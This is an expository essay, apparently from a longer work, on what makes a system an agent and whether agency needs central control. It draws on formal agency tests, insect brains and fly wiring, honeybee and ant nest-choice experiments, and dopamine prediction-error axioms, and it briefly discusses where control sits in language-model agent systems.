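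Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. They think an agent needs "something like a central processing system", by which they mean that its subsystems interact and are not independent of one another. This condition doesn't require a centre, since drivers at a roundabout also meet it. They allow that four electrons might have enough structure to count as an agent. On their account, whether a system is an agent also depends on how we describe it. An atom could be an agent if we describe it as a collection of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing without parts.

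### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) test for agency by changing the consequences of a system's actions. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right from the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times in four and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

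0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. The two chances swap. A mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start choosing left, so it is an agent. A clockwork mouse that always goes right will keep doing so, although it did just as well as the live mouse before the change.

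With some details left out, their procedure goes like this:

1. List the relevant variables, such as the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese, and identify the mechanism that sets each one.
2. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, give the system time to adapt, and see whether its way of choosing changes. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice and to changes in where the cheese usually is.
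3. Cut some of the connections to find out why it adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. So it cares about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.
4. Attribute choices that serve the same goal to the same agent.

This procedure excludes some systems that look as though they have goals. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it won't adjust if someone widens the pipe. A thermostat won't change how it operates if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. However, the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, when developers train a program by trial and error and then freeze it, the training process adapts to new consequences, but the finished program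 generally doesn't. Where the agent's border lies therefore depends partly on whether we include the process that made the system.

The border also depends on how much detail we include. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. If we list the variables for both parts, the procedure finds two agents, because the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor aims at a high rating. If we list only the action, the state it leads to and the reward, it finds one. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes.

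Kenton and colleagues' method is the most direct test of agency of the three formal methods, but it doesn't show whether an agent has a centre. In one of their examples, a person and a robot work towards what the person wants, which the robot has to learn by watching. The two have different information and make their own decisions, but the procedure treats them as one agent because they share a goal. Kenton and colleagues consider this result incorrect and hope that later work will correct it. The procedure would also treat the bakery's two branch managers as one agent, even without a head office, because they share a gain, although neither can see the other's demand.

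Having a hub doesn't make a system an agent either. If someone reversed the coin robot's motors so that a 1 lowered the arms, its chip would go on producing bits as before. So we have to disturb the suspected hub and the parts it might direct to find a centre, and then change what the system's actions do to see whether it adapts as an agent would.

### Degrees of control from within

Babcock and McShea grade agency by the layers of direction inside a system, whereas these tests seem to call for a yes or a no. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current is carrying one of them out to sea, although he is trying to swim back. The other is swimming away from some noisy children. A desire for quiet controls her muscles, and both belong to her. Babcock and McShea call this control of the self by the self and identify it with agency. By "control" they mean that changes in one thing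 reliably show up as changes in another, which is also what the experimenter looks for when she sets the coin robot's chip.

On this scale, a rock has almost no agency and a bacterium has a little. A hurricane also has a little, because the whole storm's rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it. The hurricane presumably wouldn't count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, since it has no policy that it would revise if its winds had different effects.

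Babcock and McShea also count control systems that run side by side. A dung beetle, for example, uses light from the sky to keep a straight course and probably has another system for getting round obstacles. Each adds to the beetle's agency, even if the two are partly independent. An animal with many loosely connected controllers could therefore have more agency than one with a single controller, so a high degree of agency in this sense is not evidence of central control.

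A bacterium near food follows the rising concentration towards it, so something outside the cell partly directs its path. Babcock and McShea conclude that it has less agency than a bacterium that wanders aimlessly with no food around, though they point out that the more independent bacterium will starve. This ranking seems backwards if an agent is a system whose goals explain what it does, because the goal of finding food explains the movements of the bacterium near food much better. Their scale may be a good measure of independence from the surroundings, which is different from being good at pursuing goals.

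*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale based on how a system processes information.

- **Class I** systems have no memory and respond only to their present input, as in a simple reflex.
- **Class II** systems have memory, so past input can affect the response, but they always process information by the same rules.
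- **Class III** systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

They suggest that only Class III systems can be agents, although not all of them need be. This allows for Class III systems that change without pursuing anything. A kitchen knife, for example, cuts differently after a year of use, partly because of the cutting it has done, but it isn't trying to cut better.

Deciding which class a system belongs to can be hard. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean a controller that switches fully on or fully off. They say that, apart from noise, we can work out a Class I system's input from its output. But when an on/off thermostat has the heating on, we can't tell whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15.

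A more serious problem is that the same system can fit two classes. The hospital cart that learned by scoring its turnings seems to belong in Class III, because its failed trips changed how it responded to the junction. But the formula that updated its scores never changed, so if we count the scores as memory, the cart belongs in Class II. We could describe many learning systems either way, so to use the scale we would need a principled distinction between a system's memory and its rules. Even with that distinction, a Class III system might have no centre, since it could consist of a hundred parts that each learn separately.

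### When different parts do different jobs

Control can be divided among components, with one holding a goal while others assess the situation, make a plan and carry it out. Someone who wants a garden might hire a designer to plan it and a contractor to dig it. The designer can produce a good plan without caring whether the garden ever exists. If the client decides against a pond, both the plan and the digging change, whereas if the designer moves the path, the digging changes but the client's wishes don't. We can find out who directs what by making changes like these, but no one person controls everything about the garden.

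*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar division in software. A language model, a system that learns mainly by predicting text, can't send an email or run a search by itself. Developers connect it to a separate program, which sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with text that specifies an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. The program usually also manages memory and enforces permissions.

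Suppose a system uses a model to book flights, and its program blocks any payment above £500. Replacing the model might change which flight the system prefers. Raising the limit might also change which flight it books, even if the model has no information about the limit. Either change can affect the result, so neither the model nor the program alone controls the system. We have to ask separately what controls the choice of flight, the spending, the memory and the decision to stop.

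The paper calls for treating "the locus of control as an explicit variable" in considering what these systems can do and how safe they are. Developers can keep control outside the model, in the program or with the people who use it, or train the model to do more of the work itself. The paper contrasts this with animal brains, in which prediction and action developed together within layers of feedback. It predicts that control will gradually move into the models as developers train them on the results of their actions. The finished product could look much the same, so users might not notice the change, but outsiders would have fewer places to inspect or restrict what it does.

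## Insects and insect colonies

Insects are well suited to experiments in which researchers disturb one part of a system and observe the others, because their nervous systems are small enough to map cell by cell and some insects can live for days without a head. Colonies are even better suited because researchers can remove ants, change what each one encounters, and return them.

The **central complex**, a group of four brain areas that spans the midline, is the most likely centre of control in a single insect. Heinze and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Insect Central Complex*, describe its structure as almost crystalline in its regularity. Very different kinds of insects all have one.

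### How a fly holds a course

Steering is the job of the central complex that biologists understand best. Somewhat simplified, it works like this:

1. **Heading.** Some of the cells form a ring, and at any moment one patch of the ring is active. When the fly turns, the patch moves round the ring, rather like a compass needle.
2. **Goal.** Other cells hold the direction in which the fly is trying to travel.
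3. **Comparison.** Cells on the left and right combine the two signals, and each side is most active when the goal lies on that side.
4. **Command.** The result reaches neurons that run down to the nerve cord, and the fly turns towards the side with the stronger signal.

Suppose the goal lies at an angle d to the right of the fly's heading. In a simple model, the right side has an activity of 1 + sin d and the left side has 1 − sin d. The tendency to turn right is then

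(1 + sin d) − (1 − sin d) = 2 sin d.

If the goal is 30 degrees to the right, the activities on the two sides are 1.5 and 0.5, and the fly turns right until they are equal. If the goal is directly behind, both activities are 1 and the fly doesn't turn. But as soon as it wobbles to one side, the activities differ and it turns around.

Bates and colleagues traced two connections missing from this account. Some of the cells that compare heading with goal feed neurons that probably steer the fly in flight. Another neuron carries signals from two of the steering neurons back up to the brain, where they can reach the cells that track how fast the fly is turning. The compass could therefore start to move before the fly turns.

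This is very close to Ismael's self-representational loop. The fly has a record of which way it is facing and a record of where it is going. Comparing them produces a command, and information about the command feeds back into the record. The "map" contains little more than two directions, though some insects also track distance.

Desert ants wander in search of food and then run straight home. Rüdiger Wehner and other biologists have moved ants that were about to head home. If they move an ant 50 metres east, it runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, then starts looking for its nest about 50 metres too far east. So the ant relies on a stored estimate of its position, which can be wrong.

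Two homing ants on the same patch of sand will set off in different directions if they reached it by different routes. This is hard to reconcile with Simon's remark, which Ismael adopts, that an ant's path is complicated only because the ground is.

### A model of the world or a selector

The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron think the insect brain does a good deal more than steer. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), they argue roughly as follows:

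1. When an animal moves, its senses change even if nothing else in the world does.
2. To tell its own movement from other changes, and to choose between targets, it needs a single model that combines its senses, the state of its body and its memories.
3. In vertebrates, structures in the midbrain maintain such a model.
4. In insects, the central complex and the areas connected to it do the same job.

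Klein and Barron also argue that a model of this kind is enough for subjective experience, but only the first four steps of their argument bear on whether an insect has a centre. Their later *Phenomenal interface theory* adds detail about choice. As *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* summarises it, the insect brain pairs each possible action with an expected value, picks one and revises its value according to the result. The mushroom bodies, two brain structures involved in learning, would update the values, and the central complex would keep track of where things are. According to the same summary, Klein and Barron base their approach on the assumption that insects choose actions in this way and in these parts of the brain. The assumption is a reasonable guess about where to look for a unified model, but it does not establish that insects have one.

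The second step is also weaker than it sounds, because an animal can correct for some of its own movements without a unified model. Bates and colleagues describe a fly neuron that receives signals about leg position and connects to a cell that can suppress parts of the visual system. When the fly walks, this circuit might cancel the sight of its own legs or of the ground moving beneath it. A single connection could do this without holding any information about where the fly is.

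A rival proposal compares the central complex with the basal ganglia, which Redgrave and colleagues regard as the vertebrate brain's selector. In *Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia* (2013), Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth list similarities in the genes that build the two structures, their layout, their use of dopamine and what goes wrong when they fail. They conclude that both structures derive from one in a common ancestor of insects and vertebrates, which would have lived more than 500 million years ago.

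Their list of similarities is long, but animals that face similar problems sometimes evolve similar circuits separately. Even a shared origin wouldn't tell us what the central complex does now. To select actions for the whole body, it would have to reach most of the commands that compete to control the body, and there is little sign of this in the fly's wiring. Bates and colleagues found that its output cells strongly influence only a few of the neurons that link the brain and nerve cord.

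The jewel wasp stings a cockroach in and around the central complex of its brain, then leads it by one antenna to a burrow, where the wasp's larva will eat it. A stung cockroach can still walk, swim and turn itself over, but it hardly ever starts walking on its own. It seems to have lost whatever normally triggers walking, while the circuits that move its legs still work. The venom also reaches a neighbouring cluster of nerve cells, though, so damage to the central complex may be only part of the explanation.

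### Learning without a head

The zoologist Adrian Horridge went further and removed the brain. *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* (1962) describes how he cut the heads off cockroaches and locusts and hung each one above salt water, with a wire attached to a leg. If the leg dipped into the water, it completed a circuit and got a shock. A second headless insect, wired to the first, got a shock at the same moments, wherever its own leg was.

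After about half an hour, the first insect was keeping its leg up most of the time. Horridge then gave each insect control of its own shocks. The insects that could learn from their leg position during training now received fewer shocks than their partners, although both had received the same number in training. So a general effect of being shocked doesn't explain the difference.

Psychologists later criticised experiments with paired animals, because differences in how strongly individuals react to shocks can produce a gap between the groups even if no animal learns. In 1965, Edward Eisenstein and Melvin Cohen reported a similar effect in a single cluster of nerve cells cut off from the rest of the nerve cord. Their result helps to show where the change happens, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism.

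If we take the results at face value, a leg's own circuits can change how the leg responds to being lowered, without instructions from the brain. This is conditioning in Ismael's sense, and she would not count it as self-governance. The brain may still control the legs in an intact cockroach, even if the legs can change their response without it.

### What the fly's wiring shows

Bates and colleagues mapped an intact fly nervous system, so their map can help answer the question that headless insects leave open. Of the fly's roughly 160,000 neurons, only 1,316 run from the brain down to the nerve cord and 1,849 run up from the cord to the brain. Together they make up about one neuron in fifty.

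That sounds like a bottleneck, and a bottleneck is where one would expect to find a commander. But the fly has only 1,031 effector neurons, so the descending neurons outnumber the cells whose activity they help to control. If the brain merely had to name one of a dozen behaviours, such as walking, grooming or feeding, it would need

log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits,

and four on/off fibres would be enough. Bates and colleagues instead found many parallel pathways with slightly different inputs and outputs. The cord seems to receive a great deal more than the name of a behaviour. (This tells against a brain that only issues short commands, but not against one that issues long and detailed ones.)

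To estimate how strongly one neuron can affect another, they imagined feeding a steady signal into the first and calculated how much of it would arrive at the second. Let W(i, j) be the share of neuron i's incoming connections that come from neuron j, let s be the signal put in, and let r be the resulting activity. Leaving out some scaling,

r = Wr + s = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …

after the second equals sign. Each term adds routes that are one step longer. Suppose a sensory neuron supplies 50 of an interneuron's 200 inputs, and the interneuron supplies 30 of a motor neuron's 100. The indirect route contributes 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If the sensory neuron also supplies 10 of the motor neuron's inputs directly, that adds 0.1, and the total is 0.175. Bates and colleagues put such totals on a logarithmic scale and calculated some 24 billion of them.

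Their main finding is that the strongest influences on an effector usually come from sensors in the same part of the body. Across the 14 body parts they compared, scores were clearly higher within a part than between parts. For instance, the strongest influence on the throat muscles comes from sensors in the throat, which the muscles stimulate whenever they move. The crop, where a fly stores food, influences these muscles more weakly and could slow feeding as it fills.

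The longer connections can also settle conflicts between behaviours. One descending neuron collects touch signals from the antennae and other parts of the body. It can stiffen all six legs and, through another neuron, inhibit a cell that triggers walking. So a fly that gets bumped might brace itself and stay put without any circuit having to compare standing with walking. Bates and colleagues liken this to robots in which one module can override another or use its abilities.

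Bates and colleagues also divided most of the fly's brain and nerve cord into 13 networks. Ten had above-median influence on at least one group of effectors. The network around the central complex and the olfactory network, which includes most of the mushroom bodies, did not have above-median influence on any group. The researchers conclude that these two regions supervise certain actions, mainly walking and steering, and that the fly can do without them for many others.

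A low score is weak evidence against a centre, however. The score measures how close two neurons are in the wiring, so a central process that seldom changes its instructions and passes them on through intermediaries would score low. Better evidence for limited supervision comes from experiments, cited by Bates and colleagues, in which damaging or silencing these regions had limited and specific effects on behaviour.

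The researchers warn that the scores don't demonstrate working connections and can't replace experiments. For example, a score has no sign, so a neuron that stops a muscle may look as influential as one that drives it. Biologists already knew the functions of only 9.3 per cent of the ascending and descending neurons, and the mapping team inferred the rest from the wiring. The team had identified the cells on both sides of only 18 per cent of the detected synapses. The map comes from one female fly, which the team chose partly because she turned right unusually often, in 70 per cent of 582 choices in a maze.

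Even a perfect map of an animal's neural wiring would not fully explain its behaviour. *Light, heat, action* (2015) gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had by then known its wiring for about 30 years but still couldn't explain its behaviour from it, because hunger, experience and other internal states change how well the connections work.

A fly probably has a centre, in something like Ismael's sense, for keeping a course, but it doesn't seem to need one for swallowing or planting its feet. This mixture is compatible with Ismael's account, since she expects only a small part of any system's behaviour to pass through the loop. The map is harder to reconcile with the view that every action of an animal starts with a decision in one place.

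### How a honeybee swarm finds a home

In a colony, the parts are whole animals with brains of their own, and nobody has found a bee or an ant that directs the rest. The queen lays eggs and gives off chemicals that keep the workers around her, but she doesn't choose where they live. Nest choice is the best-studied decision that a colony makes, and a honeybee swarm makes it like this:

1. **Departure.** In late spring or early summer, the queen leaves a crowded hive with about two-thirds of the workers. They hang in a cluster, often on a branch.
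2. **Search.** A few hundred experienced bees fly off as scouts and inspect hollow trees and other cavities.
3. **Advertising.** A scout that has found a suitable site returns and dances on the surface of the cluster. The angle of her dance indicates the direction and its length indicates the distance. She dances longer for a better site.
4. **Recruitment.** Other scouts follow the dance, fly out and inspect the site for themselves. If they like it, they dance for it too.
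5. **Decay.** Each scout dances less after every trip and eventually stops, so a site keeps its support only if new scouts go on approving of it.
6. **Quorum.** When a few dozen scouts are at one site together, some of them return and make a high-pitched sound that prompts the others to warm up their flight muscles.
7. **Flight.** The cluster takes off, and the scouts that know the way guide it by flying fast through the cloud of bees.

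This process could get stuck if two sites were equally good. Thomas Seeley and colleagues (2012), in *Stop signals provide cross inhibition in collective decision-making by honeybee swarms*, found that stop signals between scouts help to prevent this. A scout sometimes butts a dancer with her head and gives a short beep, and a dancer who gets enough of these signals stops dancing. They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. While the swarm was still undecided, most of the stop signals a dancer received came from scouts marked at the other box.

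A small model, of the same type as theirs, shows why this matters. Let a and b be the shares of scouts that support two equally good sites, and let u be the share that supports neither. Uncommitted scouts discover each site at a rate g, supporters lose interest at a rate l, dancers recruit at a rate r, and supporters of one site silence those of the other at a rate s. Then

da/dt = g·u − l·a + r·a·u − s·a·b,

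and the equation for b is the same with a and b swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

d(a − b)/dt = (r·u − l)(a − b).

The stop signals drop out because they silence the same number of dancers for each site. They still break the deadlock, because every silenced dancer can be recruited again. Suppose that, per hour, g is 0.02, l is 0.2 and r is 1. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with about 40 per cent of the scouts committed to each site and 19 per cent uncommitted. Since 0.19 − 0.2 is negative, any small lead fades. If s is 1, an even split would leave 28 per cent committed to each site and 45 per cent uncommitted. A small lead then grows at about 25 per cent an hour, because the site with more dancers recruits more of the uncommitted scouts.

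The circuits for eating and drinking resolved a conflict in much the same way, by inhibiting each other, without a separate selector. The scouts that detect a quorum are the closest thing the swarm has to a centre, because they sense how many others are at the site and then start the whole swarm moving. But any scout can do this, and her signal means only that it is time to go.

### Colonies that choose better than ants

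If consistent choice needed a centre, colonies ought to choose less consistently than single insects. For nest sites, the experiments point the other way.

Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, studied acorn ants, whose colonies of 50 to 200 can live in one nutshell. These ants prefer a small entrance, which they can defend, and a dark interior, which suggests thick walls. Edwards and Pratt gave 26 colonies a choice between nest A, which was dark but had a larger entrance, and nest B, which was bright but had a small one. The colonies split about equally.

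Then Edwards and Pratt added a third nest as a decoy. One decoy was like nest B but even brighter, so it was worse than B and no ant had a reason to want it. The principle of **regularity** says that adding an option shouldn't make any of the old ones more popular:

P(B when A, B and the decoy are available) ≤ P(B when only A and B are available).

Many animals break the rule that adding a worse option should not change a preference between two others. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* mentions honeybees and hummingbirds, which may start to favour one of two equally good sources of nectar after a worse one appears beside them. The ant colonies tested, by contrast, did not change their preferences when worse options appeared.

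Finding no effect in 26 colonies is not conclusive. If the decoy had raised B's share from 50 to 65 per cent, only about four more colonies would have chosen B, and a difference that small can easily arise by chance. A comparison in which the same kind of decoy does affect choices is therefore useful. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave the same choice to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good nests depending on which decoy they had met, but the colonies did not.

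Colonies also choose better than lone ants when there are many options. Sasaki and Pratt offered lone ants and colonies either two or eight nests, half of them unsuitable. The lone ants did well with two, but with eight they chose a good nest only half the time, Science News reports, which is no better than picking at random. According to Inside Science, the colonies chose suitable sites 90 per cent of the time in both cases. A third difference is that colonies chose faster when two nests were similar, while single ants, like people, took longer, according to *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*. Spending less time on similar nests makes sense, because choosing the wrong one does little harm.

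These results are also a problem for Ross, who uses the single insect as his standard example of an agent because he thinks its preferences are stable. When choosing a nest, lone ants reverse their preferences, while colonies don't.

### Why ignorance helps

Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony usually knows only one of the options. A scout that finds a possible nest waits before recruiting, and waits longer if the nest is poor. She then leads other scouts to it one at a time. When enough ants have gathered there, the scouts switch to carrying nestmates, which is much faster. A good nest therefore gains ants sooner, and its lead over poorer nests grows.

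Suppose each scout finds one nest at random and accepts A and B equally often. If we add a decoy that no scout accepts, a third of first visits are to the decoy, but those scouts keep searching and are still equally likely to end up supporting A or B. An ant that has been inside both B and the decoy, however, may favor B because it seems pleasantly dark by comparison.

An ant colony can choose the better of two nests without relying on a few well-travelled ants to compare them. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes an experiment in which researchers glued radio tags to ants and used automatic doors to keep any ant that had visited one nest out of the other. The colonies still moved quickly and chose accurately. Ants that knew only the poor nest searched more, which gave them another chance to find the good one. Robinson, Franks and colleagues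 (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, use mathematical models and simulations to argue that each ant need only accept a nest above some standard of quality and otherwise keep looking.

The search for a centre requires interventions like the door experiment, which removed the only process within any one ant that could have compared the nests. The colony's choice persisted, so a system can choose consistently without a centre, at least for choices like this.

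Central control does not necessarily make choices worse. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies were better than lone ants at telling apart two similar nests, but not when the difference was easy to see. The lone ants in these experiments also had to choose a home for a whole colony by themselves, which ants in the wild don't do. And a centre can judge each option separately. If a ship's officer marked every harbour out of ten on a fixed scale, adding a filthy harbour to the list would not change the other marks. The colony seems to be consistent because its ants don't compare nests, and comparison is easy to avoid when no ant has seen more than one.

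### Can a colony change its mind?

Ismael says that colonies lack flexibility. On her account, the same conditions produce more or less the same behaviour across colonies and from day to day, because the system's design fixes how each stimulus affects each insect. She allows that conditioning can slowly alter the design.

Sasaki and Pratt tested whether experience changes which features an ant colony relies on when it chooses a nest. According to Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*, they first made 26 colonies choose between nests that differed only in entrance size, so darkness didn't help them find the better nest. When the colonies then chose between a nest with a small entrance and a darker one, 17 took the small entrance, up from 10 before the training. The shift is modest, at seven colonies. It suggests that a colony can learn which features to attend to,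 though Ismael could call this conditioning.

Harvester ants are a better challenge because they respond within hours. Mitchell (2005) explains in *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems* that when the biologist Deborah Gordon put toothpicks around their nests, more ants took up maintenance work. An idle ant is more likely to take up maintenance if she meets many maintenance workers, and a maintenance worker is more likely to switch to foraging if she meets many foragers coming home with seeds. The response to the same toothpicks can therefore vary with what the rest of the colony is doing. A changing response doesn't show that a system has a map, though, because the drinks machine's response to a coin also depended on whether it already held one.

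Gordon also found that older colonies responded more reliably than younger ones, even though their ants were no older. Mitchell's explanation is that older colonies are larger, so each ant meets more others and gets a better sample of what they are doing. This would explain the difference without crediting the colony with a memory.

The best case against Ismael involves a colony collecting information before it needs it. Nigel Franks and colleagues reported in *Reconnaissance and latent learning in ants* (2007) that rock ants inspect other nests while their own is still intact. If they have inspected a poor nest, they tend to avoid it when they later have to move. Like the hospital cart with the floor plan, the colony changed its behaviour because of something it had learned earlier, without having to fail first, since it had never lived in the poor nest.

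It doesn't follow that the colony has a chart. The ants could have left a chemical mark at the poor nest that put later visitors off, or individual scouts could have remembered it. Mitchell says that a foraging colony's scent trails together form a good model of where the food is. That seems fair, because the trails vary with the food and guide the foragers. But an ant can only use a trail by following it. If a branch falls across the trail, the ants have to find a way round on foot, whereas an officer with a chart can plan a detour round a new wreck without leaving the harbour. So "inflexible" is too strong a word for colonies, although Ismael is probably right that they can't recombine what they have stored the way a map allows.

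### Nowhere to send an order

She also claims that outsiders can't address a colony at one point, and can influence it only by changing quantities that are spread over the whole system. Beekeepers can use the queen as a point of contact, but only for one instruction, much as someone can shout "fire" to clear a theatre. If they put the queen of a swarm in a box, the rest of the swarm will usually gather round it.

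The honeybee dance is a more interesting candidate for central control. Around 1990, the Danish biologist Axel Michelsen and his colleagues built a mechanical bee that danced inside a hive. By changing the dance, they could send foragers in different directions. Outsiders could therefore give many different instructions at one spot, and the bees worked out the details of the flight themselves.

Still, the model bee reached only the few foragers that happened to follow it, and it competed with every live dancer nearby. Someone who wanted to redirect a whole swarm to a new home would have to persuade scouts one by one, and each would inspect the site before dancing for it. Walmart's central office, by contrast, can direct a shop without competing against other offices. Ismael's claim holds up reasonably well for colonies if we take it to mean that no single message commits the whole colony.

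### Consistency without deliberation

Ismael could accept the results of the nest experiments and still deny that the colony deliberated. For her, deliberation requires a process that represents a goal and works out how to reach it, and the door experiment suggests that nothing in the colony does this when choosing a nest. The colony's preferences stay steady because of how it filters nests, much as a sieve always lets small stones through.

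Her reply is good, but in making it she concedes that consistency and central control are separate properties. A colony choosing a nest is a better agent than its ants by Ross's standard, but a single desert ant running home from an unfamiliar patch of sand is a better agent than its colony by Ismael's.

The sieve comparison also leaves out how a swarm collects information. Scouts returning from distant sites dance on the surface of the cluster, and the number dancing for each site roughly reflects its quality. The sites compete for dancers until one wins. If central control required only bringing information together in one process, the dancing might qualify. But the definition also requires that the process direct the parts, and the dances invite scouts to inspect a site more than they direct them.

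The number of bees dancing for a hollow oak also has only one use, which is to help settle where the swarm will live. To find out whether a colony can apply what it learns more widely, an experimenter would have to let it learn something during one task and see whether this changes how it does a quite different one. The rock ants that remember a bad nest come closest so far, but they learned about it by inspecting nests and used what they learned to choose one.

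## Neurons

Most people would accept that a single ant has goals of some sort, whatever they think about its colony. It is much less clear whether a single neuron has any. A neuron looks like a centre because it combines many incoming signals into one output. A typical neuron in the human cortex receives signals through thousands of connections on its branches. Their effects add up near the cell body, and the neuron sends its own signal along a single output fibre.

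But combining signals isn't the same as controlling anything. A rain gauge combines many drops into one measurement without directing the rain, and a neuron may likewise have no influence on the cells that excite it. In *BI 205 Dmitri Chklovskii* (2025), an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, the neuroscientist Dmitri Chklovskii discusses the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. He thinks it isn't very useful to regard them as controllers, because the effects of their signals return to them only through the rest of the brain and the outside world, after a long delay.

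The case for a centre is slightly better within the neuron, if we treat its branches as the parts. In many neurons, the pulse also travels back into the branches, where it helps determine which connections grow stronger. The place where pulses start therefore collects signals from the branches and influences the branches in turn. But the pulse carries no separate instruction for each branch, so "directs" is too strong a word for this influence.

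### A group of neurons as a firm

Ross's definition of an agent is broad enough to include parts of a brain. Davis (2010), in *Neuroeconomics*, quotes him extending it to "that neuron, or that neurotransmitter system, or that quasi-modular circuit". A neurotransmitter system is a set of neurons that use the same chemical messenger, such as dopamine. According to Davis, Ross also requires in his 2005 book that agents limit disorder through negative feedback, which a system can do without central control.

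Ross calls this approach **neurocellular economics**. Economists who model a bakery work out how much bread would earn the most at current prices and costs, then check whether the bakery bakes roughly that much. They seldom study the baker's thoughts. Ross proposes treating a group of neurons the same way. The economist describes the information that reaches the group, works out what the group would send out if it made consistently good use of that information, and compares that with the group's actual activity. How the cells compute their output is a separate question.

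Other researchers have identified economic agents with brain regions more directly. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues proposed that impulsive behaviour results from competition between regions that discount future rewards steeply and regions that discount them less. Ross notes that later brain scans seemed to refute the idea that brain regions discount at different rates. He expects many simple models of this kind to fail, but considers it a strength that they are so easy to test.

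### Three conditions on a dopamine signal

Ross's main example of neurocellular economics is a model of dopamine. Researchers once thought that dopamine neurons simply signalled reward. Then Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in a thirsty monkey that heard a tone shortly before it got fruit juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkey learned the connection, they fired at the tone instead of at the juice, and their firing dropped if the juice didn't come. This suggested that the neurons signal a **reward prediction error**, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

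Researchers can't observe rewards or expectations directly, so they usually assume a formula for each and look for brain activity that follows the result. In *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean show that this method can prove little. They simulated one published experiment and found that the prediction error and the reward itself rose and fell almost together, so a region that only tracked money would have looked like a prediction-error region.

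Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics*, instead asked what must be true of the activity whatever the formulas are. Let δ(z, p) be the dopamine released when someone holding lottery p learns that they have won prize z. They state three axioms:

1. **The order of prizes doesn't depend on the lottery.** If δ(z, p) > δ(z′, p), then δ(z, p′) > δ(z′, p′).
2. **The order of lotteries doesn't depend on the prize.** If δ(z, p) > δ(z, p′), then δ(z′, p) > δ(z′, p′).
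3. **Fully expected prizes all have the same effect.** If z and z′ are each certain, δ is the same for both.

If there are only two possible prizes and activity obeys these axioms, it is always possible to assign rewards and expectations so that the activity rises with the reward and falls with the expectation. With more prizes, this requires further conditions.

Suppose the lotteries pay either $5 or −$5. The table gives the signal that each of three simple theories predicts, with surprise measured as the probability that the outcome would not happen.

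| | Win, 25% chance of winning | Lose, 25% chance of winning | Win, 75% chance of winning | Lose, 75% chance of winning | Certain win | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward alone | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

A surprise signal violates the first two axioms. It violates the first because it is stronger for winning in one lottery and for losing in the other. A signal of reward alone violates only the third axiom, so an experiment needs to include prizes that people know they will get.

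Caplin and Dean, with Paul Glimcher and Robb Rutledge, used these two prizes in a brain scanner. They gave people lotteries with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of the better prize and measured brain activity when they revealed the result. They repeated each combination of lottery and prize to average out noise, and used statistical tests to compare the signals as the axioms require. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area rich in dopamine receptors, satisfied the axioms. Caplin and Dean acknowledge that the scanner does not measure dopamine itself.

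In *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) found that activity in four regions passed the axiomatic test: the striatum (which contains the nucleus accumbens), the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex. The anterior insula failed, so its overall activity can't be a reward prediction error under any definition of reward or expectation. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that it may signal something more like surprise.

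A brain region may be the wrong unit to test, though. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula* (2023) reports, from recordings inside the brain, that some groups of insula cells responded to surprise, while others mixed in among them responded to results that were better or worse than expected. The signal from a scan of the whole region could therefore violate the axioms even if many of its cells obeyed them, just as a couple's combined purchases can fail a test for a single utility function even if each partner's own purchases would pass.

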